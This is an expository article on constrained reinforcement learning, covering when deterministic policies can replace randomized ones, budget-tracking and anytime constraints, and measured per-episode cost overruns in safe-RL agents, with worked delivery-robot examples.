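A deterministic policy can match the best randomized one if the environment is random enough. Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) prove this in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* for discounted problems in which the starting state and every next state have atomless distributions. In an atomless distribution, no single state has positive probability, as with a position or temperature that varies continuously.

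Suppose the weight of each parcel varies continuously and affects neither reward nor cost. The delivery robot can then take the shortcut whenever the parcel weighs less than a threshold that 60% of parcels fall below. This policy is deterministic, so anyone who weighs the parcel can predict the robot's route. It has the same expected reward and cost as the randomized policy.

In the general proof, Feinberg and colleagues first show that some randomized stationary policy is optimal. They then use Feinberg and Piunovskiy's result that, in an atomless problem, a deterministic stationary policy can match any policy's expected totals for the reward and every constrained quantity at once, however many limits there are. The first step needs some technical conditions, for example that rewards and transition probabilities don't jump in certain ways as the agent's choices change.

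In a finite problem, some states always have a positive probability, so the theorem never applies, though the idea may still work approximately. If the robot can sort parcels into only seven equally common weight classes, it can use the shortcut for four of them, for an expected cost of 5.7 and a reward of 7.4. With 1,000 equally common classes, it can use the whole budget.

A random starting state is not enough to guarantee that a deterministic policy can replace a randomized one. Suppose each episode begins at a random point in the depot yard, but the robot then always passes through the same door and must choose its route there. If its state at the door records nothing about where it started, a deterministic policy makes the same choice every time. The theorem excludes this case because the move to the door leads to a single state with certainty. Many simulated robots have the same property,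 since their next state is fully determined by the current state and action.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable policy exists, but finding it is a separate problem. A neural network that has to generalize smoothly from one state to the next may be unable to represent it. The weight rule can also concentrate harm. Under the randomized policy, the robot is equally likely to take the shortcut to any customer, but under the weight rule, it takes the shortcut on every delivery to a customer who orders only light goods.

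### Training with noise and switching it off

Engineers who train robots with continuous controls, such as motor torques, usually add random noise to a deterministic policy so that the robot tries new behavior. They can remove the noise after training. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when this is safe for a policy trained under cost limits.

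The analysis covers two kinds of noise. Action noise perturbs the agent's action and is drawn again at every step. Parameter noise perturbs the policy's weights once before each episode, and the agent then follows the perturbed policy deterministically for the whole episode. The result is a mixture policy centered on the policy without noise, and the agent almost certainly never runs exactly that central policy during training.

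Removing the noise changes the expected reward and each expected cost by at most

L · σ · √d,

where σ is the size of the noise and d the number of quantities it perturbs. L measures how sharply the expected totals respond to a change in those quantities. The bound follows from averaging. The noisy policy's expected cost is an average over nearby deterministic policies, and if cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, the average can't be far from the value at the center. For action noise, d is the number of controls, but L grows with the length of the episode. For parameter noise, d is the number of weights, so a network with 10,000 weights has √d = 100.

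The policy can therefore exceed the budget once the noise is removed, though the excess shrinks in proportion to σ. Whether removing the noise raises or lowers the expected cost depends on the shape of the cost function. Suppose a robot chooses a speed of 0.7, the cost is 10 times the speed squared, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected cost is 10 × (0.49 + 0.04) = 5.3 with noise and 4.9 without it. Now suppose the cost is 10 times the speed but never exceeds 10. A robot that aims for a speed of 1 and ends up at 0.8 or 1.2 with equal probability has an expected cost of 9, which meets a budget of 9. Removing the noise raises the cost to 10, so the deployed policy exceeds that budget.

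The bound gives no guarantee for the delivery robot with two routes. Suppose its policy has one parameter θ and takes the shortcut whenever θ is positive. The cost then jumps from 0 to 10 at θ = 0, so no finite L exists. With normally distributed parameter noise of standard deviation 1, training can settle at θ = 0.25, where the perturbed parameter is positive in about 60% of episodes and the expected cost is 6. Without the noise, the robot always takes the shortcut and the cost is 10, the same result as rounding the policy.

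Montenegro and colleagues also assume that the noisy and the deterministic problem both have a saddle point. The second assumption is strong because it rules out a gap between the best reward and the lowest dual bound. The robot with two routes has such a gap when it may not randomize. If the deterministic policies under consideration include one that is optimal among all policies at the right Lagrange multiplier, the assumption implies that no randomized policy within the budget does better than the best deterministic one. The theory therefore covers problems in which using a deterministic policy loses no reward, and it concerns how to reach the deterministic optimum through noisy training.

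Even then, the bound on the final error in the convergence proof includes a term proportional to σ/ω, where ω is the weight of the penalty on large multipliers. For a target error of ε, Montenegro and colleagues suggest making both σ and ω proportional to ε. This keeps σ/ω the same however small ε is, so a constant error remains in the bound, as they acknowledge. By their formula, this choice takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁸ samples, depending on the problem. Making σ proportional to ε² instead would remove the constant error but raise the order to between 1/ε⁸ and 1/ε¹⁰. They also warn that very low noise can slow learning in practice.

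Rozada and colleagues propose an alternative that trains a deterministic policy directly and relies on the environment's own randomness for exploration. The method handles one limit, and its sample-based version needs on the order of 1/ε¹⁸ trial runs to reach an error of ε, so halving the error takes about 260,000 times as many runs.

The experimental results look more favorable than the theoretical ones. In a linear control problem with a cost on the actions, removing action noise lowered the cost considerably, and the deterministic policies consistently met the limit. In a related task with a simulated robot that controls its velocity and acceleration, the deterministic policies violated the limit less than the noisy ones. The cost in that task is quadratic, so some reduction is expected, as in the squared-speed example. In a small grid world with walls, removing the randomness made almost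 no difference.

Montenegro and colleagues then varied the noise for simulated swimming and hopping robots whose cost was the energy they used. They tried noise variances from 0.01 to 1, with five training runs per setting. For both kinds of noise, the more they used in training, the more the cost changed when they removed it. Very high parameter noise also made learning worse. An intermediate level gave the deterministic policy with the highest reward within the cost limit, so a designer may have to train at several noise levels and test each result without noise.

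In these control tasks, costs vary smoothly with the robot's actions, and a robot can meet its energy budget by moving a little slower. The tasks are therefore a weak test of what happens when an agent must choose between a low-cost action and a high-cost one with nothing in between.

### Seeding and hashing the coin

An operator can also keep the probabilities and make the random choices repeatable. Computers usually produce random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the robot logs its seed for each delivery, an investigator can later reproduce every choice it made.

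Hashing computes the toss from the situation itself, using a function that turns any input, such as an order number, into a number that looks random but is always the same for that input. The robot could scale this number to between 0 and 1 and take the shortcut if the result is below 0.6. Anyone with the function and the order number can check the decision. Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan compared several ways of replacing randomized classifiers with deterministic ones in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (2019).

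The result depends on what goes into the hash. If the input is only the robot's state, and every delivery starts in the same state at the depot door, every delivery gets the same result. There is then a 60% chance that the robot takes the shortcut every time, as if the operator had made a single random choice at deployment. In a task with several steps, the input should also include the step number. Otherwise, a robot that waits or drives on at a junction with equal probability would repeat its first choice, and half of such robots would wait forever.

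Hashing the customer's name instead of the order number always gives each customer the same treatment. With 100 customers who order equally often, the function might assign the shortcut to 55 or 65 of them. The average cost has a 46% chance of exceeding 6, and if it does, it stays above 6 until someone changes the function. The operator can keep the average cost at exactly 6 by ranking the customers by hash value and assigning the shortcut to the lowest 60. But the people who live along the route to those 60 customers then bear the whole cost.

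Predictability also lets a customer who knows the function and can choose the order number pick one that produces the faster route. If many customers do so, the average cost rises above the budget. Adding a secret key to the input prevents this, and an auditor who holds the key can still check each decision.

If each delivery has a new order number, the hashed policy's costs are statistically the same as those of the original coin-flip policy. An auditor can work out in advance which deliveries will take the shortcut, but about 60% of deliveries will still cost 10.

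## Policies that keep track of past cost

The outcome of a coin toss, hashed or not, does not depend on the cost the agent has already incurred. If the delivery robot has taken the shortcut five times in a row, the coin still gives the sixth delivery a 60% chance of the shortcut. A robot that recorded its costs could avoid the shortcut after several high-cost deliveries, and in many problems such a record makes the coin unnecessary. The kind of record determines how much the agent can guarantee about a single episode.

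### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start from a problem with three states, R0, R1 and R2. From R0, the agent must move to R1 or R2. From either of those, it can stay or go back to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time in R1 and at least a third in R2, as a patrol robot might with two areas to watch. While meeting these requirements, it should spend as much time as possible in R0.

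The two requirements leave at most a third of the time for R0. An agent that tosses a fair coin in every state to choose between its two available moves spends a third of its time in each state, so this policy is optimal. No deterministic policy based only on the current state can do as well, because it always leaves R0 in the same direction and so neglects one of the regions.

Suppose a designer tries to get the same behavior from a single reward of 1 per step in R0, w₁ in R1 and w₂ in R2. If both weights are below 1, the agent gets the most reward by going back and forth between R0 and the region with the larger weight, and never visits the other one. If the larger weight is above 1, the agent gets the most reward by staying in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every step gives the same reward, so all policies are equally good. The desired policy is therefore optimal only when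 every policy is, as with the delivery robot at a penalty of 0.6.

An agent with memory can solve the problem without randomizing. It can repeat the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which spends two of every six steps in each state, much as the ten-step agent alternated work and rest. This cycle is easy to find by hand, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues wanted a method that finds such switching behavior in any problem.

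### Keeping the price running after training

This method makes the Lagrange multipliers part of what the agent observes. The agent trains on random combinations of states and multipliers, and any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can teach it to maximize the reward weighted by those multipliers. This produces one policy that can act under any multiplier values. Training doesn't update the multipliers.

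The updates happen during deployment. All multipliers start at zero, and time is divided into epochs of T₀ steps. After each epoch, the agent updates the multiplier for region i:

λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η(c_i − f_i)),

where c_i is the required share of time in the region, f_i the actual share during the epoch and η the step size. This is the usual price update, applied to what the agent has just done.

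As long as the multiplier doesn't hit zero, it equals η times the sum of all past shortfalls. In the three-state experiment, an epoch lasts 10 steps and η is 0.5, so a multiplier of 1 means the agent is 20 steps behind in that region. Just above this value, the best policy changes from going back and forth to staying in the region. The agent stays until it has made up enough time, and the multiplier falls again.

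After 1,000 epochs, the agent's probability of staying in R1 was still jumping between 0 and 1. The agent never spent exactly the required third of an epoch there, but its average over all epochs was a third. To get this average in all three states, the agent has to spend about two thirds of its epochs going back and forth and one third staying in a region.

Because the multiplier cannot fall below zero, the agent can build up only limited credit for past caution. If the delivery robot used this method with η = 0.05, its multiplier would be zero after a year on the cautious route. It would then take the shortcut three or four times in a row before the multiplier rose high enough to stop it, the same as after a week of cautious deliveries.

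The robot's five-round training cycle becomes useful if the depot keeps running it on real deliveries. The total cost then never exceeds the budget for the deliveries so far by more than 8, whereas choosing routes by coin flip would typically leave it about 150 above or below budget after 1,000 deliveries. The price has to keep changing, though, because if it were frozen at deployment, as a trained model normally is, the robot would always take the same route.

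### The guarantee and its time scale

The main theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues covers an agent that follows the best policy for the current multipliers in every epoch. It has three conditions:

- Some policy exceeds every requirement by a positive margin.
- The difference between each constrained reward and its requirement is never larger than some number B at any step.
- The average reward in an epoch is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average.

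Then, with probability one, the long-run average of every constrained reward meets its requirement on the agent's actual run. The expected long-run average of the main reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum.

The first part is a sample-path constraint, so it is stronger than a limit on expected cost. The third condition is hard to meet exactly. In the monitoring problem, an agent that has been staying in R2 must pass through R0 to reach R1, so the next ten steps don't quite match the new policy's long-run behavior. A second version of the theorem allows for this, but it requires sufficiently long epochs and a further assumption about the dual function, and it adds a small loss of reward. Both versions assume that the exact best policy is available for every multiplier, which a neural network can only approximate.

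Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tested the method on an agent that moves around a 10 × 10 square and must spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. After a million training iterations, they ran it 100 times for 200,000 steps each, updating the multipliers at every step. Every run met all four requirements, and the average time in each region was well above its minimum. The requirements add up to only half of the agent's time, and the main reward was zero, so the agent had nothing to gain by neglecting a region. The experiment shows that the switching works in a continuous space, but it does not test how much reward the method preserves when goals conflict.

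The theorem covers infinitely long runs and gives no bound for short episodes. In the three-state problem with the settings above, both multipliers take more than 200 steps to pass 1. Until then, the agent spends half its time in R0 and only about a quarter in each region. In a 30-step episode, the agent would spend 10 steps in one region and 5 in the other, although it needs 10 in each. A shortfall of 20 steps is negligible after 200,000 steps, but it is more than the 10 steps a 30-step episode requires in each region.

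An operator could carry the multipliers over from one episode to the next. The guarantee would then cover the whole series of episodes, and low-cost episodes could still offset high-cost ones.

### Adding the remaining budget to the state

For a task of fixed length, the agent can instead track its remaining budget. Suppose the depot gives the delivery robot a budget of 60 for ten deliveries. The robot subtracts 10 after each shortcut, so after six shortcuts nothing is left and it must take the cautious route for the other four deliveries. The total cost is exactly 60, and the total reward is 76, the same as the average reward from using the coin.

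If the remaining budget is part of the state during training, the agent can also learn when to use it. For example, if the shortcut gave more reward in the afternoon, the robot would learn to save its budget in the morning. A rule that only blocked the shortcut once the budget ran out would not make the robot save any for later.

A low-cost action can lead to a state where high costs are unavoidable, so checking only the cost of the next action is not enough. In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) calculate Q(s, a), the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s. An agent with a remaining budget δ may take the action only if Q(s, a) ≤ δ. After an action with cost c, the remaining budget becomes (δ − c)/γ, where dividing by the discount factor γ accounts for later costs counting less. They prove that in a deterministic environment,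 a deterministic policy stays within the total budget exactly when it follows this rule.

With random transitions, the rule can leave the agent without any permitted action. Suppose a robot has 5 left in its cost budget and can either finish its work on its own side of a river at no cost or cross a bridge. On the other side, the street is clear half the time and blocked the other half, when the only detour costs 8. The expected cost of crossing is 4, so the rule permits it. But if the street is blocked, the robot still has only 5 left, so the rule does not permit the detour.

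Brahmanage and Kumar solve this by changing what the agent keeps track of. Their soft update is

δ′ = V(s′) + (δ − Q(s, a))/γ,

where V(s′) is the lowest expected future cost from the next state. The robot had 5 and needed 4 on average, so it has 1 to spare. Ignoring discounting, its new budget is 0 + 1 = 1 if the street is clear and 8 + 1 = 9 if it is blocked. The two average 5, so the expected cost stays within the limit, and the robot always has a permitted action. However, half of the crossings cost at least 8 with a budget of 5. The number in the state is no longer the money left, because it goes up when the robot is unlucky.

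The soft update can also be too strict. It gives the robot the same spare amount on both streets, even if using all of it on one street would earn more. It also rules out the best policy for a single delivery with a budget of 6, because the shortcut costs 10 and the rule checks each action separately, although the limit applies only to expected cost. The robot would then earn 4 instead of 7.6. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their rule may exclude some policies that meet the limit.

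### Results with budget-conditioned policies

Brahmanage and Kumar designed BCRL for offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed set of recorded experience. BCRL first learns the cost estimates while ignoring reward. It then adds random budgets to the recorded steps, always large enough to permit the recorded action, and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on the result. This avoids the oscillation of a Lagrange multiplier and lets an operator choose the budget after training. During deployment, BCRL relies on the tendency of offline algorithms to stay close to their data instead of explicitly blocking forbidden actions, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained networks.

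In a small grid world where the agent sometimes slipped, the method met the budget and earned slightly less reward than the best policy from a linear program. The gap closed as slips became rarer. On each of 38 standard simulated tasks, BCRL's average cost was within the limit, and on 16 it also had the highest reward of all methods that met the limit.

Individual results can differ widely from these averages. In one navigation task, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 2.10 times the limit. Some results must have been over the limit, because the standard deviation could not have been above 0.5 times the limit if every result had been between zero and the limit.

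BCRL also learned to steer ships through the Singapore Strait from about two years of recorded traffic. Coming within 555 meters of another vessel incurred a cost of 1. In the most congested scenarios, BCRL's close-encounter rate was 26%, compared with 30% for the human captains, and it reached its goal 88% of the time. One competing method had a close-encounter rate of 11% but never reached its goal.

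### Sharing out the budget at every step

A safety filter can use the remaining budget without retraining the agent. The filter in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left and uses the result as the highest permitted cost for the next action. It lowers this threshold further in dense or rapidly changing traffic. If the learned policy proposes an action above the threshold, the filter replaces it with a fallback action with the lowest predicted risk.

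With a budget of 60 for ten deliveries, the threshold starts at 6, so the filter blocks the shortcut. The threshold rises to 6.7, 7.5 and 8.6 as the robot takes the cautious route, and reaches 10 at the fifth delivery. The robot can then take the shortcut on all six remaining deliveries.

| Method | Ten deliveries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coin with probability 0.6 | random | 60 on average, above 60 in 38% of cases |
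| Running multiplier, starting at zero | seven shortcuts, mostly early | 70 |
| Remaining budget | six shortcuts, then four cautious | 60 |
| Equal share of remaining budget | four cautious, then six shortcuts | 60 |

Under the equal-share rule, the total cost can't exceed the budget, because no action uses more than its share of what is left. Tomashevskiy's theorem instead assumes that the thresholds add up to no more than the budget. The equal-share thresholds can add up to more than that (about 176 over ten deliveries without any cost), but the total cost still stays within the budget. Either way, the filter must know the cost of an action before the agent takes it, and a fallback with a low enough cost must always exist, which may not be true for a car about to be hit from behind.

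In four simulated driving tasks, the filter reduced the average collision rate of a learned policy from 8.2% to 0.7%. This is weak evidence for the budget rule. Tomashevskiy compared the filter only with no filter, so a fixed threshold might have worked as well, and he doesn't report how episode costs compared with the budget. His appendix also gives almost identical standard deviations for collision rate, proximity risk and minimum distance, though these are measured on different scales. Someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these figures.

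### Limits on every possible history

With a limit on expected cost, a policy that tosses a coin can exceed the limit on one outcome if the other outcome is far enough below it. If every outcome has to meet the limit by itself, tossing a coin has no benefit.

McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study anytime constraints, which require the running total of cost to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one. Checking every step matters when some costs are negative. If a car with a 50-liter tank burns 60 liters and then takes on 30, its net use is only 30 liters, but it would have run out of fuel before refilling.

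Under an anytime constraint, the agent needs to keep track of its past cost. Suppose it has two steps and a budget of 1. Driving gives a reward of 1 and has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, while waiting has no reward or cost. An agent without memory can drive at only one of the two steps, because driving at both could cost 2. An agent that remembers its past cost can drive first, then drive again if the first trip cost nothing, which raises its average reward from 1 to 1.5.

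A policy that keeps track of past cost doesn't need to randomize when the budget must be met with probability one. If a randomized policy meets this constraint, every action it might take after a given history leads only to histories that stay within the budget. At least one of those actions has an expected future reward as high as the average over all of them. Always taking that action removes some histories and adds none, so the new policy still meets the constraint and earns at least as much. Making this change at every history where the policy randomizes gives a deterministic policy.

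The argument fails for a limit on expected cost because removing a history changes the average cost, as when the delivery robot stops taking the cautious route.

### The price of an anytime limit

An anytime limit reduces the reward by 3.6 for the robot with two routes and by 0.2 for the robot at the three junctions. A ban on randomization causes the same reductions, because each robot's best deterministic policy never exceeds the budget.

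These policies can be much harder to compute. Randomizing no longer makes the knapsack problem easy, so it remains NP-hard. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets the constraints is NP-hard. For example, the robot that has to split noise between two districts can no longer meet both limits by randomizing.

McMahan and Zhu solve the problem by adding the total cost so far to the state, which turns it into an ordinary Markov decision process. Their algorithm works forward from the start and lists only the totals the agent could reach without risking a violation. For the three junctions, the possible totals after the last one are 0, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8. The list stays short if costs are multiples of a coarse unit, but with arbitrary costs it can double at every step. In their experiments with randomly drawn costs, a problem with 15 steps took about a minute.

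Rounding costs down to a grid, as in McMahan's later method, makes the list much shorter but lets the agent slightly exceed the budget. With a tolerance of 10%, McMahan and Zhu solved problems with 100 steps in about 2 seconds. As before, running the algorithm with a smaller budget avoids any excess. In theory this can lose a lot of reward, but the loss was small in their tests with up to 50 steps, even in the worst of ten trials.

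### Recursive limits under uncertainty

If the agent can't fully observe the state, a cost limit that must hold in every possible outcome may rule out almost every policy. In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) propose a limit that is less strict than this but stricter than an ordinary limit on expected cost.

In an example from Ho and colleagues, a rover can drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A earns more but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certainly clear. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, and the rover's expected cost must not exceed 5. The expected cost of tunnel A is 8 if the sensor indicates rocks and 2 if it doesn't. Both readings are equally likely, so always taking tunnel A has an expected cost of exactly 5 and meets the limit. A rover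 following this policy enters tunnel A even when the sensor indicates rocks, although tunnel B is clear. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction". Requiring a deterministic policy wouldn't prevent it, because always taking tunnel A is already deterministic.

They require the policy to meet the limit again after every possible history h of actions and observations:

W(h) + γ^t V(h) ≤ b.

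Here W(h) is the expected cost of the actions so far, given what the agent had observed when it took them, and V(h) is the expected cost from now on. The number of steps taken is t, and the budget is b. After a reading that indicates rocks, tunnel A would bring the left side to 8, so the rover must take tunnel B. The same rule would stop the robot from crossing the bridge with a budget of 5, since a blocked street would leave it needing a budget of 8.

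Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets these limits, some deterministic policy is optimal. Suppose a policy randomizes between two actions after some history. The limit holds after each action, whatever the agent observes next. Averaging over those observations shows that each action by itself keeps the expected total within the budget. The designer can therefore drop the action that earns less. This argument would fail if the limit applied only at the start. Under a recursive limit of 6, the delivery robot could never take the shortcut.

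The recursive limit still allows the rover to exceed its budget through bad luck. If the sensor finds no rocks, tunnel A has an expected cost of 2 and the rover may take it, but one in five of these trips damages the wheels. Only uncertainty about the true state can put the rover over budget, since it may no longer choose an action whose expected cost exceeds the budget.

In six test problems, policies from a standard solver for limits on expected cost broke the recursive limit in 36% to 75% of trials, while those from Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS, never broke it. In the five problems where both earned positive rewards, the ARCS policies earned between 2% and 39% less. In a simplified version of the tunnel problem, for example, they earned 10, compared with 12 for the standard solver. The standard solver earned only 6.12 there if it recalculated its plan after each observation, because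 its first decision was based on accepting the risk later.

Some of the lost reward comes from the algorithm. When Ho and colleagues set the cost limit so high that it had no effect, ARCS earned a reward of 14.9 after five minutes on one of the larger problems, while a solver without constraints earned 23.9. ARCS must treat the same belief about the world as a separate case for each amount of cost already incurred, so it has many more cases to examine. It handles only one type of cost, and on some problems it may never finish.

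## Measured episode costs in trained agents and language models

Simple arithmetic gives the delivery robot's episode costs, but measuring a trained neural network's costs requires running the policy many times and recording the cost of each run. Most published tests report only the average. In 2026, three research groups also reported how costs varied between episodes. Some of their agents met the budget on average but exceeded it in about a third of episodes.

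### Violation rate, excess cost and the worst tenth

The violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the budget b. The excess cost is the average of max(0, C − b), where C is the episode cost, so an episode within the budget counts as zero. The two measures are related by

excess cost = violation rate × average overshoot of the episodes that exceed the budget.

For the delivery robot's 0.6 policy, that is 60% × 4 = 2.4.

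A third measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average cost of the worst episodes, often the worst 10%. For the delivery robot, the worst 10% of episodes have an average cost of 10.

All of these costs are estimates. Vignola and colleagues point out that an expected cost is an average over infinitely many runs, which experimenters can only approximate with a finite number. Rare high costs make the estimates less reliable. If a policy has a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest, there is a 35% chance that ten test episodes will all have zero cost, making the measured average zero.

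### A compliant average with frequent overruns

Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, compared five versions of an agent on CarGoal1, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a simulated car drives to goals among hazards. The benchmark's standard cost budget is 25 per episode. Each version had five training runs, with 1,000 test episodes per run. The last column of the table is calculated from the two before it.

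| Limit on | Agent sees its past cost | Training budgets | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Mean cost of those episodes | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | no | fixed | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 | 6.7 |
| Expected cost | yes | fixed | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 | 9.3 |
| Expected cost | yes | random | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 | 7.6 |
| Excess cost | yes | fixed | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 | 0.06 |
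| Excess cost | yes | random | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 | 0.6 |

All three agents with a limit on expected cost met the budget of 25 on average, but they exceeded it in 29% to 36% of episodes, and those episodes cost about twice the budget. Letting the agent see its past cost did not reduce the overruns while the limit still applied to average cost. The agent had the information it needed to keep each episode within the budget, but no incentive to use it.

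The last two agents must keep their excess cost practically zero. Low-cost episodes cannot offset high-cost ones under this limit. Excess cost is never negative, so no policy could go below a limit of exactly zero, and the Lagrange multiplier could rise but never fall. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore allow a small tolerance.

The agent trained with random budgets earned 9% less reward than the first agent in the table and exceeded the budget a third as often. Its mean cost was also lower, 11.0 instead of 19.2, so part of the improvement may come from general caution, which a lower budget on expected cost could also produce.

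### When the tail was controllable

Tetteh and Fleming ran a similar test with five standard methods that limit expected cost. They used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which a simple robot must reach goals or press buttons among hazards. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes with a cost budget of 25, and they call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst ten episodes is no more than 25.

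None of the policies was tail-safe. The worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies also exceeded the budget on average. On PointGoal1, the three methods with the highest reward had mean costs of 47 to 52.

The policies that met the budget on average did little of the task. On PointGoal1, the CPO method had a mean cost of 19 but a reward of 2.9, compared with about 25 for the best methods. Its worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 139, which accounts for 13.9 of the 19, so the other 90% cost less than 6 on average. In a later test on PointPush1, the researchers' own method, OQ-SAC, had a mean cost of 20 and earned no reward. Its worst tenth of episodes had a mean cost of 204, so nearly all of its cost came from them.

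These averages cover several training runs. The 19 for CPO is the mean of three, so one of those policies may have exceeded the budget even when averaged over its own episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four kinds of stricter training, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state. On PointGoal1, the reward fell towards zero as the penalties grew, while the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. They suggest the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to do its task.

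The results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit. OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of four such tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. Simply lowering the training budget also worked in some cases. In a single training run with a budget of 10 instead of 25, a standard primal-dual method produced a tail-safe running policy that earned about 60% as much reward as OQ-SAC.

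The researchers conclude that an agent's worst episodes were controllable when it could reliably produce episodes with both low cost and high reward. OQ-SAC earned a high reward on two running tasks while staying within the budget in all or nearly all episodes. On PointButton1, only 7% of episodes stayed within the budget, though some of those also earned a high reward.

They present this as an association, because every task with a controlled tail involved running and every other task involved navigation. The CarGoal1 results suggest that navigation alone doesn't prevent control of the tail. The CarGoal1 agent that exceeded the budget in 0.7% of episodes must have had an average cost of at most about 25.6 in its worst tenth of episodes, even if the rest of that tenth cost exactly 25. The two studies used different robots and training methods, so their results don't directly contradict each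 other.

Even when few episodes exceed the budget, they can exceed it by a lot. In one run on PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within the budget, but the worst ten averaged a cost of 116. The six episodes over the budget must therefore have averaged at least 177.

### Fewer overruns, equal excess

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt to a new task without changing their network weights. The agent reads a record of its earlier episodes and adjusts its behavior, much as a language model follows examples in a prompt.

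Their baseline, Safe AD, learns by imitating recorded learning histories. Their addition, A-Lag, keeps updating a Lagrange multiplier λ after every test episode. The agent picks actions with probabilities proportional to

π(a) · exp(−λ ĉ(a)),

where π(a) is the original probability of action a and ĉ(a) its predicted immediate cost.

In two of the tasks, a simulated robot has to run without knowing the speed limit. Each test deployment has ten episodes and a budget drawn at random between 0 and 15.

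| Task and method | Mean cost | Violation rate | Average overshoot | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, Safe AD | 5.55 | 35.6% | 6.1 | 2.17 |
| Ant, A-Lag with λ held at 0 | 3.54 | 21.0% | 7.4 | 1.56 |
| Ant, A-Lag | 4.08 | 18.4% | 12.1 | 2.23 |
| HalfCheetah, Safe AD | 3.70 | 12.3% | 20.0 | 2.46 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag with λ held at 0 | 3.89 | 18.2% | 12.1 | 2.20 |
| HalfCheetah, A-Lag | 3.59 | 15.8% | 12.6 | 1.99 |

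Every mean cost in the table is below the average budget of 7.5. In Ant, A-Lag exceeded the budget about half as often as Safe AD, but by twice as much when it did, so their excess costs are nearly equal. In HalfCheetah, A-Lag exceeded the budget more often than Safe AD, but by less.

In Ant, which method is safer depends on the harm. A-Lag is better if any overshoot shuts the robot down, the two methods are about equal if harm is proportional to the overshoot, and Safe AD may be better if large overshoots do disproportionate damage. Safe AD also earned more reward (351 compared with 286).

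The multiplier explains only a small part of the difference between the violation rates in Ant. With λ held at 0, A-Lag trains its policy on the same objective as Safe AD, yet its violation rate was already 21.0%. Kwon and colleagues note that such differences can come from variation between training runs. Turning the multiplier on lowered the rate by only another 2.6 points and raised the excess cost from 1.56 to 2.23. It also lowered mean cost by 0.06 in one of the three training runs and raised it by 0.22 and 1.45 in the others.

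### Where the spread comes from

Two episodes of a trained agent can cost different amounts because the policy chooses actions at random, the environment behaves randomly, or the episodes start differently. A mixture of training runs or checkpoints adds to the spread. Reducing the spread requires knowing which source matters, since making the policy deterministic does not fix a bad starting position.

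For a single policy, the variance of the episode cost splits into two parts:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s₀)] + Var(E[C | s₀]),

where s₀ is the starting state. The first part is the spread among episodes with the same start, and the second is the spread between the average costs of different starts. Take the delivery robot with a second, zero-cost depot. If it starts at the main depot 75% of the time and takes the shortcut from there with probability 0.8, the variance is 24, of which 12 comes from the coin and 12 from the starting depot. A deterministic policy would remove only the coin's half.

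To measure the two parts, an experimenter would have to run the policy many times from each starting state. Neither study in the table below reports this comparison.

| Source of spread | Tetteh and Fleming | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own randomness | removed, only the mean action | present, not separated |
| Random transitions | not separated | not separated |
| Starting state | varies, with new layouts in navigation | varies, along with task and budget |
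| Training run | one to five per result | three, with some results for each run |
| Training checkpoint | final policy only | final policy only |

The spread that Tetteh and Fleming found cannot come from random actions, because their policies were deterministic. One running policy's episodes still formed two separate clusters: in 85 of 200 episodes the cost was more than ten times the budget, while others had low costs. Simulators for such tasks normally add no randomness, so small differences in the starting state probably determined which cluster an episode fell into. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure how much more spread the stochastic version would have added.

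A-Lag draws its actions at random, so Kwon and colleagues' results describe a stochastic policy. The 18.4% figure pools 13,500 episodes from 30 speed limits, 15 random budgets for each limit and three training runs. It includes the first episodes of each deployment, when the agent has not yet found the speed limit. It therefore doesn't measure how often one trained agent with one budget would exceed that budget.

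Neither study compared checkpoints, although primal-dual training can swing between safe and unsafe policies from one round to the next. In one run by Tetteh and Fleming, an agent with an adjustable multiplier earned a reward of 2,715 about two thirds of the way through training, but its final policy scored −628. The researchers measured the first figure during training and the second with the deterministic policy, so the drop could come from the later checkpoint, the removal of randomness, or both.

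### Language models and average harm

Text generation by a language model also fits the definition of a constrained Markov decision process. The state is the prompt and the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and an episode is one complete answer. The starting state is random because the prompt varies. The policy is stochastic because the model normally draws its tokens at random.

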